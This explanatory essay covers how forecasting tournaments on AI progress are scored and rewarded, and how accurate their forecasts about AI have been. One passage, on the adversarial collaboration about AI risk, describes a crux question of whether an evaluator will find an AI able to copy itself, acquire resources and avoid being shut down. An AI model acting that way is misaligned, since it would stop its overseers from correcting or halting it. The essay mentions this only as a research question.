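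Since March 2024, Metaculus has used the Peer score, which measures how much better a forecaster's log score is than the average of everyone else's. Prizes are proportional to the square of each forecaster's total Peer score, and forecasters with negative totals get nothing. In an example from Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, three forecasters with totals of 1,200, 600 and 300 receive $762, $190 and $48 from a $1,000 pool.

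Metaculus made the change partly because a single person had sometimes won more than 90% of the pool, which discouraged people who fell behind early. When it applied both rules to past tournaments, the best forecaster's average share fell from 41% under the old rule to 21% under the new one, while the top ten's combined share rose from 61% to 73%.

Metaculus calls the new rule "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions. Squaring rewards some risk-taking, but the reward matters less as a forecaster's total grows. If someone has a total of T from other questions and scores x on the next one, the square becomes T² + 2Tx + x². A gamble that lowers the average x by one point reduces the average of 2Tx by about 2T, so it helps only if it raises the average of x² by more than that. The required increase is 2,400 for the forecaster with 1,200 points, but only 200 for someone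 with 100 points. The squared rule is therefore least reliable for beginners, in short tournaments and for people near the middle of the ranking.

Free entry to Metaculus competitions adds to the temptation, since people whose gamble fails lose only time and a chance at a prize. Metaculus also no longer pays prizes below $50, so someone on course for $45 has an extra reason to take a risk.

### Other ways to gain from a bad forecast

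Sempere and Lawsen found other problems, some of which arise even when every forecaster is honest. If a platform ranks forecasters by their average Brier score, they can improve their averages by avoiding difficult questions. Someone with an average of 0.16 has an incentive to skip any question with a true probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. One solution is to require a forecast on every question. Metaculus currently gives zero points for a skipped question instead, so skipping can't raise a good forecaster's total.

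If a platform rewards the number of forecasts, people can do well by copying the crowd. Metaculus calculated that a program copying the crowd's median would have come first in its Trade Signal Tournament and won about 15% of the prize pool. If its owner had shared it with ten friends, the copies would probably have taken most of the money without adding any information. This is another reason to hide the crowd's forecast at first. The site's early analysis suggested that hiding it for 20% to 30% of a question's life would push even a somewhat smarter copying program into the bottom half of the ranking.

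Scores that compare forecasters with each other also give them a reason to make their rivals do worse. Someone could also look better by entering terrible forecasts from extra accounts. Tournament rules usually forbid this, but it may be hard to detect. Withholding useful information is easier and breaks no rules. One of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus told Sempere and Lawsen that they had started commenting less, especially in tournaments with cash prizes.

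People may even spread false information. In 2017 an unknown pollster called Delphi Analytica released a poll that put the singer Kid Rock ahead of Debbie Stabenow, a US senator from Michigan. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a contract on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 cents. A political scientist suspected that the people behind the poll wanted both attention and a chance to profit from the fall. Delphi Analytica denied that it existed to move the markets. Sempere and Lawsen didn't consider false information an urgent problem for forecasting tournaments, but thought it could become one if the prizes grew.

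One proposal is to pay forecasters partly for improving the group's forecast, so that sharing information becomes profitable. This only works if each person's payment depends directly on the combined score. If the organisers use the score to divide a fixed pool, people are competing again. Without a fixed pool, the organisers can't tell a funder in advance how much the tournament will cost.

The most surprising fault was in the scoring of Good Judgment Open and other sites using the same software. These sites averaged a forecaster's Brier score only over the days until the question resolved. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks and otherwise can't happen, but the question stays open for a year. If the event happens, the first two weeks determine the whole score. If it doesn't, they count for only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who reports x for those weeks and zero afterwards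 has an expected penalty of

0.1(1 − x)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × x²,

which is lowest at x = 74%. Metaculus avoids this by counting the remaining days after an early resolution.

Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the problem to IARPA during the original competition, but the other participants voted not to fix it. The superforecasters' platform now uses a proper scoring rule. Sempere and Lawsen guessed that the flaw had only a small effect on the published findings about how to combine forecasts. They noted that the Good Judgment Project's lead over other teams was too large for this flaw to explain.

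### Impatient forecasters

Even correct scoring can't make people care as much about a reward in five years as about one next month. Sempere and Lawsen quote a comment by the forecaster Misha Yagudin on whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook under antitrust law by January 2025. A Yes could bring him many points soon, but a No would take years to resolve, and by then he probably wouldn't care about his score. The same applies to any AI question of the form "Will this happen before 2030?"

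*Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) calculates how impatience changes the best forecast under the Brier score. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, including a 20% chance of happening early, and a forecaster values an early reward 1.5 times as much as a late one. The best forecast is then (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 55%.

They then looked for this pattern in forecasts by 202 active Metaculus users. On questions with a fixed answer date, such as elections, forecasts were close to the actual frequencies. On questions that could resolve Yes early but No only at the deadline, forecasts were too high. They estimated that events of this kind that happened 70% of the time got an average forecast of 79%. The gap remained when they compared forecasts made by the same person and adjusted for topic.

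People may also overestimate how often dramatic changes happen, which would make forecasts on deadline questions too high even without impatience. This would also explain why forecasts are too low when a question asks whether something will *not* happen, although Hoga and Lehmann cite that pattern as evidence against a cognitive bias, which they think is unlikely to cause it. The study shows that forecasts on deadline questions tend to be too high, but not how much of the excess comes from the rewards.

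For AI, the two errors may partly cancel out. Impatience leads people to predict early breakthroughs, while both experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Only about 3% of the deadline forecasts in Hoga and Lehmann's data concerned AI, so taking nine points off every AI forecast would be a mistake.

### The Forecasting AI Progress tournament

Metaculus had to deal with many of these problems in Forecasting AI Progress, which opened in December 2020. Metaculus wanted a large set of AI forecasts over different periods, partly so that it could learn how best to combine them. The pool was $50,000, of which $6,500 was for essays. The rest went to the top five forecasters in each of four categories:

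| Prize | Questions | Total | First place | Fifth place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Likelihood | About 30, looking 6 months ahead | $7,000 | $2,200 | $900 |
| Hill Climbing | About 30, looking 12 months ahead | $9,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Deep Learning | About 30, looking 24 months ahead | $7,500 | $2,500 | $900 |
| Bayes | All three rounds | $20,000 | $7,500 | $1,500 |

The separate prizes gave people a reason to forecast each period carefully. The overall prize was the largest, at 46% of the money for forecasters, and it rewarded people who did well across about 90 questions, which is a sensible way to reduce the influence of luck. But many of the questions depended on the same general progress in AI, so a forecaster could still win by being right about one trend.

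Metaculus told entrants to expect the highest score if they reported their true beliefs. This was good advice for maximising their score, but not necessarily for winning money. First place overall paid $7,500, fifth paid $1,500 and sixth paid nothing, so someone who expected to finish sixth might reasonably have gambled on a few bold forecasts.

The timetable probably limited this kind of gambling. Entrants had two months to submit forecasts for each round, and even the shortest round had a six-month horizon. They would have known little about their standing when they forecast, so they couldn't easily protect a lead or take extra risks to catch up. The rules also banned people from entering the parallel contest on Hypermind, another forecasting platform, if it used the same questions. Otherwise someone could have made opposite gambles on the two sites to improve their chance of winning at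 least once.

The money came from Open Philanthropy, which later commissioned Arb Research's list of AI questions. It recommended a $121,124 contract with Hypermind to work with Metaculus on the tournament, which was to cover hardware, benchmarks, research trends and economic effects. It also had a $100,000 contract with Metaculus. The two contracts totaled $221,124, more than four times Metaculus' prize pool. A funder planning a tournament can therefore expect prizes to be only part of the cost.

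Incentives were weakest for the distant questions. First prize for the 24-month round was $500 less than for the 12-month round, although the winner had to wait a year longer. Questions that would resolve after the payout didn't count towards rank, so entrants could meet the requirement to answer them by entering any number. Metaculus admitted that these might be the most important questions for understanding AI's future. It promised to keep tracking performance on them, so entrants who cared about their long-term record still had some reason to try.

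### Paying for forecasts about the distant future

A larger prize can make up for some of the delay. Someone who discounts future money by 10% a year values $100 in ten years at about $39 today, so the organisers would have to offer about $259 to give the same incentive as $100 now. But people discount at different rates, and forecasters also have to trust that the organisation will still exist and remember to pay them.

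Organisers can also split prize money between near and distant questions. Metaculus did this in a biosecurity tournament, with $15,000 for questions about 2024 and $10,000 for questions about 2032. The early prizes keep people involved but give them little reason to work on the later questions.

Organizers can also pay people before anyone knows the answer, by comparing their forecasts with someone else's. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament did this with reciprocal scoring. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, describes an experiment that compared reciprocal scoring with ordinary scoring. Respondents paid through reciprocal scoring were slightly less accurate than those paid according to the true answers, but the difference wasn't significant, and they spent as much time and consulted as many sources. Both groups did better than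 people who had simply reported their opinions.

This is encouraging, but the review notes that the set-up differed from reciprocal scoring as its inventors defined it. The researchers also needed questions with known answers to measure accuracy. On a question about AI in 2100, participants may share much less evidence and have more reason to guess each other's prejudices.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose comparing each forecast with that of a better-informed person. People forecast one after another, and after each forecast there is some chance that the market closes. The organisers then pay all but a few of the participants according to how well they predicted the final forecast. If that forecast is r, someone who said q gets a score of

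r ln q + (1 − r) ln(1 − q).

This is the log score, with the final forecast in place of the true outcome. Forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting the average value they expect for r. Suppose someone believes an event is 20% likely and expects further evidence to lead the last forecaster to say either 10% with probability two-thirds or 40% with probability one-third. The weighted average is 20%, so the best report is their own belief.

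The argument relies on the last forecaster knowing everything the earlier ones knew and interpreting it the same way. If a sceptic about AI risk expects the last forecaster to be an alarmist, the sceptic does better by raising their own forecast. In 2022, the experts and superforecasters still disagreed after months of discussion, so who goes last could matter a great deal. These methods can pay people promptly for careful work, but they can't establish that the group is right.

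### Fees, points and profits

Expert panels avoid most of these problems by paying for participation. LEAP's experts get the same basic fee whatever they predict, so this part of their pay gives them no reason to exaggerate. The organisers pay the fee straight away, so it works equally well for questions about 2027 and 2040. But a careless answer earns the same fee as a careful one, so LEAP needs its additional prizes or the experts' own interest to encourage effort. Flat fees also become expensive with a large group, whereas a prize pool costs the same for 50 entrants as for 500.

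Many tournament sites reward people mainly with reputation. Metaculus ranks people on leaderboards and awards medals, grouping questions by length so that longer-term questions count towards longer-duration medals. Points cost almost nothing, but they can distort forecasts too. Most of the forecasts in Hoga and Lehmann's study had no money attached. A title can also work like a prize for the top few, as when Good Judgment selects superforecasters from the top 2% of its public site. Sempere and Lawsen add that people can enter many competitions and publicise only their best results. Keeping winners anonymous would prevent this, but organisers might then need to offer more money.

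In a prediction market, a trader can profit without beating every other trader, but a market that gives its prizes to the traders with the most play money has the same problem as a tournament that pays the top few. A simple fix, mentioned by Witkowski and colleagues, is to draw one winner at random, with each trader's chance proportional to their balance.

Distant questions are difficult for real-money markets as well. Suppose a contract that pays $1 in five years costs 31 cents, and a trader thinks the probability is 35%. The expected gain is 13% over the five years, but a savings account paying 4% a year would earn 22%. Unless the market pays interest on the money tied up in it, the trader has no reason to correct the price.

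### Where the prize money goes now

Metaculus' largest recent AI-related prizes are for building AI systems that make forecasts, rather than for making forecasts about AI. *Launching the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series Q3* announced the first four tournaments in the series, which were quarterly and worth $30,000 each. The spring 2026 tournament, which started on January 5, had a $58,000 prize pool and allowed no human involvement in the forecasts. Metaculus (2026) then announced another $50,000 for the summer. Together, the two seasons offered more than twice as much prize money as the Forecasting AI Progress tournament.

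Contests for people are smaller and usually cover many subjects. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) offered $10,000 for questions on US politics, AI, international affairs and culture. Only the forecasts standing on January 17 counted towards the prizes, so contestants couldn't change their strategy as results came in. The Metaculus Cup, which runs three times a year and covers current events, has offered $5,000 per tournament.

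The Future of AI series offers no prizes, so its forecasters have to care about the questions or about their forecasting record. That record may take more than twenty years to complete, because Metaculus gives the series' end date as January 2, 2048.

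## Do paid comments and workshops make forecasts better?

Suppose 50 forecasters all give an event a 50% chance, and one of them finds evidence that makes it 80% likely. If she changes only her own forecast, the group's mean rises to 50.6% and the median stays at 50%. If she posts the evidence and everyone accepts it, the group's forecast becomes 80%, and its expected Brier score falls from about 0.25 to 0.16. The organisation using the platform wants her to share, but she loses her advantage over her rivals if she does. Under Metaculus' Peer score, which compares each person with everyone else, she would earn about 19 points on average by keeping quiet and none by sharing.

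Forecasters seem to respond to this incentive by sharing little. Sempere and Lawsen found that most forecasts on Good Judgment Open had blank comments. Of the ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus, five commented on 6% or fewer of the questions they answered, and only one commented on more than 21%. Lack of time may also explain this, since someone who forecasts on hundreds of questions can't write up each one. Sempere and Lawsen also worried that forecasters who share information would gradually fall in the rankings, because the others would have both the shared information and their own.

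After the first round of the Forecasting AI Progress tournament drew few comments, Metaculus required each participant to write at least three in later rounds. A rule like this can't force people to share their best ideas, but a comment prize gives them a reason to. Metaculus AI had less conflict between sharing arguments and competing than most tournaments because it paid its cash prizes to commenters, so a forecaster who shared a good argument risked only their rank.

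Comments can also help a group combine its forecasts. Suppose everyone starts at 50%, and two people then move to 70%. If they read the same article, the group should probably say 70%. If each found separate evidence, the odds multiply, (7/3) × (7/3) ≈ 5.4, and the group should say about 84%. The group can't tell which case it is in until the forecasters explain their reasons. *Tell Me Why* (2025) makes this argument formally and designs a payment scheme that pays people the most for reporting both their beliefs and their reasons honestly, provided everyone else does too. The proof assumes ideal reasoners, and real forecasters may not be able to say exactly what moved them.

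### What can a judge reward?

A judge can check a comment's sources and arithmetic and decide whether other people could reuse its model. But on most AI questions, a judge who has to choose a winner this month can't yet tell whether the comment made the forecast more accurate, because the outcome isn't known. Suppose a comment moves the crowd's forecast from 40% to 55%. The crowd's Brier score improves from 0.36 to about 0.20 if the event happens, but worsens from 0.16 to about 0.30 if it doesn't.

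Lagerros didn't use a single measure to judge contributions for the Metaculus AI prize. The examples of good contributions included explanations, models and a way to settle an awkward question about whether a StarCraft program had an unfair advantage in how fast it could act. Under that method, the organisers would find the people who had called an earlier program unfair and check whether at least half of them accepted the new one. That comment might not change anyone's forecast, but it would make the question easier to resolve. The prize didn't formally favour length, since someone could win with a handful of comments or with dozens of one-sentence ones.

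Other organisers have used more explicit criteria. In a contest about the work of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, three GiveWell researchers scored comments out of 10 for each of clarity, reasoning and impact, according to *Winners of the Forecast With GiveWell Series*. They didn't see the commenters' names, which kept them from favouring people they knew. However, 20 of the 30 points were for clarity and reasoning, and a clear, well-reasoned comment can still be wrong. One judge was the researcher closest to the grant being discussed. That researcher was probably best placed to notice new evidence, but may also have been the hardest to persuade that the grant was a mistake.

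Good commenters aren't always the most accurate forecasters. RAND and Metaculus ran a student contest with 21 questions on subjects such as North Korean nuclear tests and coups in Africa, and gave separate prizes for accuracy and for comments on what could drive the outcomes. Two students wrote 19 of the 24 winning comments, and neither finished in the top five for accuracy. Two of the top five won comment prizes, but for only one comment each. Explaining and forecasting may be different skills, or the best commenters may have helped their rivals overtake them. The prize appears to have been $200 per winning comment, up to $1,600 per person. Without that limit, the most prolific winner would have received $2,600. Paying per comment also gives people a reason to split one good idea into several posts.

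Sempere and Lawsen suggested multiplying a comment writer's forecasting score on the question by a judge's rating of the comment. A comment that sounded helpful would earn little if its writer forecast poorly. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament went further by rewarding rationales that improved other people's accuracy. Both methods discourage misleading arguments, but organisers have to wait for the question to resolve before paying anyone, and by then many readers will have moved on.

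### Two essay contests

Metaculus set aside $6,500 of the Forecasting AI Progress prize pool for the Dreyfus Prize, an essay prize named after the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. It wanted essays because readers often can't tell from a probability alone what is driving it or how to act on it. According to Metaculus' *AI Progress Essay Contest*, forecasters sometimes discussed these questions in comments, but the site didn't directly reward them for it.

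The contest received more than 20 entries, and four people won the five prizes. Metaculus' *Results from the AI Progress Essay Contest* summarises the winning essays. One, by marius.hobbhahn, compared the Metaculus community's answers to different questions about AI take-off. Forecasters expected a slow take-off when the questions were about the economy or science in general, but a fast one when they were about transformative AI directly. Either the community was very uncertain or its forecasts contradicted each other, which would not have been visible from any one question alone.

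Another winner, ege_erdil, estimated that the world economy had about ten doublings left before a period of much faster growth. To expect this acceleration within about 20 years, a reader would need evidence roughly six times as likely to appear if it was coming as if it wasn't. He didn't think progress in AI had provided evidence that strong. Because he gave his reasoning and not only a date, readers who disagree can say whether they reject the historical estimate or his view of AI. But when Metaculus announced the winners, it didn't report whether the essays had changed or improved anyone's forecasts.

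The Impactful Forecasting Prize, a smaller contest in February and March 2022, did record how far essays moved a judge. Its organisers had hoped for 100 entries from 25 people and got 13 from eight, according to *Impactful Forecasting Prize Results and Reflections*. They awarded $4,000 to four entries, none of them about AI:

| Subject | Prize | Judge's forecast before | Judge's forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|
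| Genetic engineering raises IQ by at least 10 points by 2050 | $1,500 | 56% | 50% |
| Synthetic biological weapons infect 100 people by 2030 | $1,000 | 41% | 35% |
| Date when carbon capture costs less than $50 a ton | $800 | 2039 | 2055 |
| Number of gene-edited babies born by 2030 | $700 | Wider range | Fewer very high values |

The organisers had planned to judge entries mostly by how much they changed the judge's best guess. While judging, they realised this encouraged one-sided essays that pushed the judge as far as possible in one direction, so they decided to give roughly equal weight to the change in the forecast, the judge's increased confidence in it, and the essay's value as a basis for other people's work. The first-prize essay moved the judge's forecast by only six percentage points, but its literature review made him much more confident in the new figure.

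The original rule may also have discouraged people from entering. The first-prize winner said his forecasts were close to the judges' on many of the questions, so he didn't think he had much to contribute. Yet a funder about to spend money based on a 50% forecast could benefit from a careful argument that 50% is right.

The essays were longer and better than the organisers had expected. The organisers guessed that people either spent a lot of time trying to win or didn't enter at all. A large prize for a few essays therefore seems suited to getting literature reviews, but poorly suited to getting short corrections, such as a two-sentence note that everyone has misread the resolution criteria. It's too early to know whether the changes in the judge's forecasts made them more accurate, since the earliest deadlines are in 2030.

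### What happens in a workshop

In a workshop, people can question an argument as soon as they hear it. An older form of group forecasting is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately, a coordinator sends them an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and they answer again. The anonymity helps people change their minds and makes them less likely to follow the most senior person. Forecasting workshops often use a shared document or video call instead, but many follow similar steps.

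Suppose five people are asked the question about a StarCraft II program that matches AlphaStar for under $10,000 by the end of 2020. Before anyone speaks, they privately write down 10%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 80%. The mean is 33% and the median is 25%.

They then exchange their reasons and any models they have built. Both think an attempt would have an 80% chance of success, but the person at 80% is certain that somebody will try, while the person at 20% thinks there is only a 25% chance of that. Their disagreement is about people's motives, not the technology. Without the models, they might have spent the whole session discussing how AlphaStar works.

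The moderator starts with this gap because it's the largest. The group might look for laboratories or hobbyists planning such a project, and find one that is interested but has no funding. Everyone then privately writes a new forecast. If the new forecasts are 15%, 20%, 25%, 30% and 50%, the mean falls to 28% and the median stays at 25%. The organisers should keep both sets of forecasts so they can later check whether the discussion helped.

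The first estimates have to be independent for the errors to cancel out. If n people make errors of typical size σ, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ).

If ten forecasters are each typically off by 15 percentage points, their average is typically off by about 4.7 points when their errors are independent and about 11 points when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The latter is slightly worse than the average of two independent forecasters. One confident person who speaks first could cause much of that correlation.

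Mellers and colleagues list other ways groups go wrong. Members may leave the work to each other, follow earlier answers without checking them, or discuss what everyone already knows and never hear what only one person knows. Information that only one person has is more likely to come up if members write down their estimates and reasons before the discussion. The revised forecasts will usually be more alike, so a workshop improves the average only if the information people gain helps accuracy more than the loss of independence harms it.

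### The Good Judgment Project's experiments

The strongest evidence that discussion can improve forecasts comes from two years of experiments inside the Good Judgment Project. In the first year, from September 2011 to April 2012, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine groups. In three groups, people worked alone. In another three, they worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts. In the remaining three, they worked in teams of up to 25, sharing news and criticising each other's arguments on a website.

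The researchers also randomly assigned people to one of two trainings, each about 45 minutes long, or to no training. One taught people to imagine different futures and map them with decision trees. The other taught them to look up base rates, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Everyone who answered enough questions received $150 regardless of accuracy, so team members had no financial reason to hide information from each other.

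The table gives first-year Brier scores for questions that were open for at least a month. It leaves out the decision-tree training, which helped less than the probability training, and halves the published scores to put them on the 0-to-1 scale:

| How people worked | Probability training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | No | 0.220 | 0.200 | 0.155 |
| Alone | Yes | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.145 |
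| Alone, seeing the crowd's forecasts | No | 0.210 | 0.195 | 0.150 |
| Alone, seeing the crowd's forecasts | Yes | 0.180 | 0.170 | 0.115 |
| In a team | No | 0.210 | 0.165 | 0.110 |
| In a team | Yes | 0.175 | 0.150 | 0.095 |

In the middle two weeks, training lowered the error of people working alone by 10%. Teamwork without training lowered error by about 18%, and the two together lowered it by 25%. The benefit of teamwork grew from about 5% in the first week to 29% in the last, as one would expect if members were sharing news. Both effects remained after the researchers adjusted for how early people forecast and how often they updated.

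The results were largely the same in the second year, when teams were smaller. Untrained team members again had about 18% less error in the middle two weeks than untrained people working alone. Training helped people in teams less than it helped people working alone. In the first week, trained teams scored slightly worse than untrained ones, 0.200 against 0.190.

Team members who commented more were more accurate. The correlations were 0.19 and 0.22 in the two years, so the number of comments accounted for only about 4% to 5% of the variation in accuracy. This part of the study wasn't randomised either. Enthusiastic people probably write more comments and do more research, so paying someone to comment more might not make them more accurate.

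These results may not apply directly to an AI workshop. The teams had eight to ten months together and training in how to explain forecasts and criticise each other constructively, far more than a 90-minute session can provide. They could also share a steady supply of news about world politics, and there may be much less news on a question about AI in 2040.

The scores are also for individual forecasters, while a platform's clients mostly use the average forecast. To illustrate with invented variances, suppose people working alone have an average score of 0.200 and their forecasts have a variance of 0.05. Their average forecast then scores 0.150. If team members score 0.165 but agree so closely that the variance is only 0.01, their average forecast scores 0.155. The average forecast could therefore be slightly worse even if every team member were better informed, so an organiser who wants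 to improve it has to test it directly.

Teams can also become overconfident together. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. The trained teams scored 0.72 on the question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone. One surprise doesn't outweigh two years of better scores, but surprises are much of what AI safety organisations worry about.

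### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

A discussion can be useful even if nobody changes their forecast, because it may show why people disagree or lead them to a better question. In April and May 2023, after the persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for both benefits in a 22-person adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out what would settle their dispute.

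Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe two groups of 11 people, one worried about AI and one sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. All 22 forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

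The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median worried participant. The sceptics first read a set of essays on AI risk, and most also attended question sessions with outside experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change what they believed. The rest of the discussion happened on an online forum, where moderators started threads on the main disagreements and occasionally stepped in when people became combative.

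The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. They turned 33 of them into forecasting questions, on which people spent about ten minutes each, and chose four for forecasts that took about an hour.

The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, narrowing the gap by about a fifth. The discussion may have caused only part of this change, or none of it. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously. GPT-4 had just come out, and the project had no comparison group that followed the news without talking to the other side.

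### Why the best question closed so little of the gap

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics who distrusted theoretical arguments would take such a demonstration seriously. Worried participants would be somewhat reassured if several more years of progress passed without one. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the two groups by only about one percentage point.

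This gain seems small for so much work, and part of the reason is arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect a high chance of becoming much more worried. The chance that evidence will raise their estimate to 1%, for example, can be at most 10%, because a 20% chance would by itself contribute 0.2% to today's estimate, twice what they believe. A single question about the next seven years is also unlikely to settle what happens over the following seventy.

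The cruxes were more useful for locating the disagreement. The worried group's best questions were mostly about progress in making AI systems safe, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress weren't strong cruxes for either side, though they are among the most popular subjects for forecasting questions. A funder who wants both sides to agree might therefore learn more from a test for dangerous abilities than from another benchmark forecast.

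A survey at the end of the project supports Karger's judgement that the two sides understood each other. Each group summarised the other side's case much as that side did itself. The sceptics thought that many things would have to go wrong and that killing everyone would be very hard, while the worried participants thought that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The worried participants' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics.

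*The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* praises the project's list of cruxes but says it is hard to use them to improve one's own model of the world. It quotes the forecaster Eli Lifland, who thinks AI safety needs deep research into specific topics more than shallow guesses. That criticism is fair for ten-minute forecasts, but it applies less to the participants' written arguments, which show readers what each side thinks the evidence is.

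Adversarial collaborations in academic research have a mixed record too. In about 34% of the answers in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars reported that somebody had changed their beliefs. In 24% they reported no change, and in 41% they said it was complicated. Researchers in these projects can often run an experiment together, which isn't possible for questions about the year 2100. It would therefore be surprising if arguments about those questions changed more minds.

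### How to test the 2019 methods

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of the comment prizes or workshops at Metaculus AI. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* compares the later tournament with 34 resolved questions from a separate AI subdomain, where top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts had made predictions. But the questions and the people differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a prize or workshop.

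A trial of workshops could give each question to two groups of eight people, drawn at random from the same pool. Everyone would first record a private forecast. One group would then hold a 90-minute workshop, while the members of the other spent 90 minutes researching the question alone. The solo research controls for time, since people may improve simply by spending longer on a question. Everyone would then submit a final forecast, and the organisers would score each group's average forecast after the question resolved and compare the two scores.

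The trial would have to be large, and the 2019 schedule had only six workshop dates. Suppose a workshop lowers the average forecast's Brier score by 0.03, and the difference between the two groups' scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the organisers would need about (2.8 × 0.15 / 0.03)² = 196 questions. If 16 people spent 90 minutes on each question, they would spend roughly 4,700 hours in total. The organisers would need even more questions if many of them depended on the same advances in AI.

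To test comment prizes, the organisers should randomise questions instead of people, because a comment can help everyone who reads it. They could offer prizes on a random half of the questions and, on every question, show the comments to a random half of the forecasters. Comparing the forecasters who could read the comments with those who couldn't would show whether the comments helped. Comparing questions with and without prizes would show whether the prizes improved the comments, although forecasters might neglect the questions without prizes to work on the others. Using separate groups of forecasters for the two sets of questions would avoid this.

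The same trials could measure the other benefits without waiting for any question to resolve. Participants could summarize their opponents' view, and the opponents could grade each summary without knowing who wrote it. AI safety researchers could rate questions from workshops and questions people wrote alone, without knowing which were which. Workshops might be worth holding for the questions they produce, even if they don't make forecasts more accurate.

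## How accurate have these platforms been about AI progress?

The fullest early evidence comes from Metaculus' Forecasting AI Progress tournament. In 2023 Open Philanthropy published Javier Prieto's analysis of the results, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. By June of that year, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. Forecasters predicted numbers, such as the best score on a benchmark, the market value of a technology company or the number of papers on a topic. Prieto graded Metaculus' own aggregate forecast as it stood when each question closed to new predictions.

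### Somewhat better than a flat line

The tournament forecasts had an average log score of 0.701, on a scale where a uniform forecast gets 0. The average for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17. If both figures use natural logarithms, the tournament forecasts typically put about twice as much probability density on the true answer as a uniform forecast would (e^0.701 ≈ 2), and forecasts across the whole site put almost nine times as much.

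Prieto suggested that the tournament's questions were harder, or that people worked on them less carefully despite the prizes. The gap could also arise because the score depends on how wide a range of answers the question writer allows. Suppose forecasters spread their probability evenly between 40 and 60, and the answer is 50. If the question allows anything from 0 to 100, their curve is five times as high as the uniform one and they score 1.61. If it allows anything from 0 to 200, the same forecast scores 2.30. Ranges a little over four times as wide on the rest of the site as in the tournament would account for the whole gap.

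About 70% of the tournament forecasts beat a uniform forecast, which gives every outcome equal probability. Even someone who knew the exact probabilities for the sum of two dice would beat a uniform forecast only two-thirds of the time.

Forecasts weren't more accurate on questions with more forecasters. Between 25 and 100 people answered each question, and Prieto thought most of the benefit of a crowd probably comes with fewer people than that. The formula for averaging correlated errors supports this. If any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, going from 25 people to 100 reduces the typical error of their average by only about 1.5%, compared with 50% if the errors were independent. An organiser who already has 25 forecasters may therefore gain little by recruiting 75 more of the same kind.

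Prieto also found no strong evidence that forecasts were less accurate when a question resolved about two years after closing than when it resolved within one year. However, the 95% interval for the effect ran from −0.002 to 0.002 points per unit of time. If the unit was a day, that interval includes a loss of 0.73 points over a year, which is more than the average score.

### Too low on benchmarks, too high on other measures

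To look for bias, Prieto checked where each true value fell within the forecast distribution. If forecasters are unbiased, the true value should fall in the half that implies faster AI progress about as often as in the slower half. Taking all the questions together, he found no sign of bias.

The errors cancelled each other out because forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, though by no more than chance could explain. The difference between the benchmark questions and the other questions was statistically significant, except perhaps for the economic ones.

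AI may be improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects on the rest of the world lag behind. Prieto raised this possibility but had doubts about some of the indicators. One was the total power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. Some of the fastest don't contain graphics chips, the usual hardware for AI. Another was the number of new papers in a six-month period, which may depend more on conference schedules than on how quickly a field is growing.

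When forecasts were overoptimistic, they missed by a wide margin, with the result falling below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and 50th. A well-calibrated forecaster would see results below the 10th percentile only a quarter as often as between the 10th and 50th. Prieto saw no common cause for the biggest misses, and none seemed to be due to the bad luck of a paper coming out the day before the deadline.

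### The questions on the separate subdomain

The top Metaculus users and AI safety experts who forecast on the separate subdomain did better than the tournament's forecasters. Prieto found that they scored an average of 1.766 on the subdomain's 11 resolved numerical questions, compared with 0.701 in the tournament. On the 23 yes/no questions, they averaged 0.246. If zero on that scale means a 50% forecast, they typically gave around 60% probability to what happened. Their forecasts showed no bias towards fast or slow progress.

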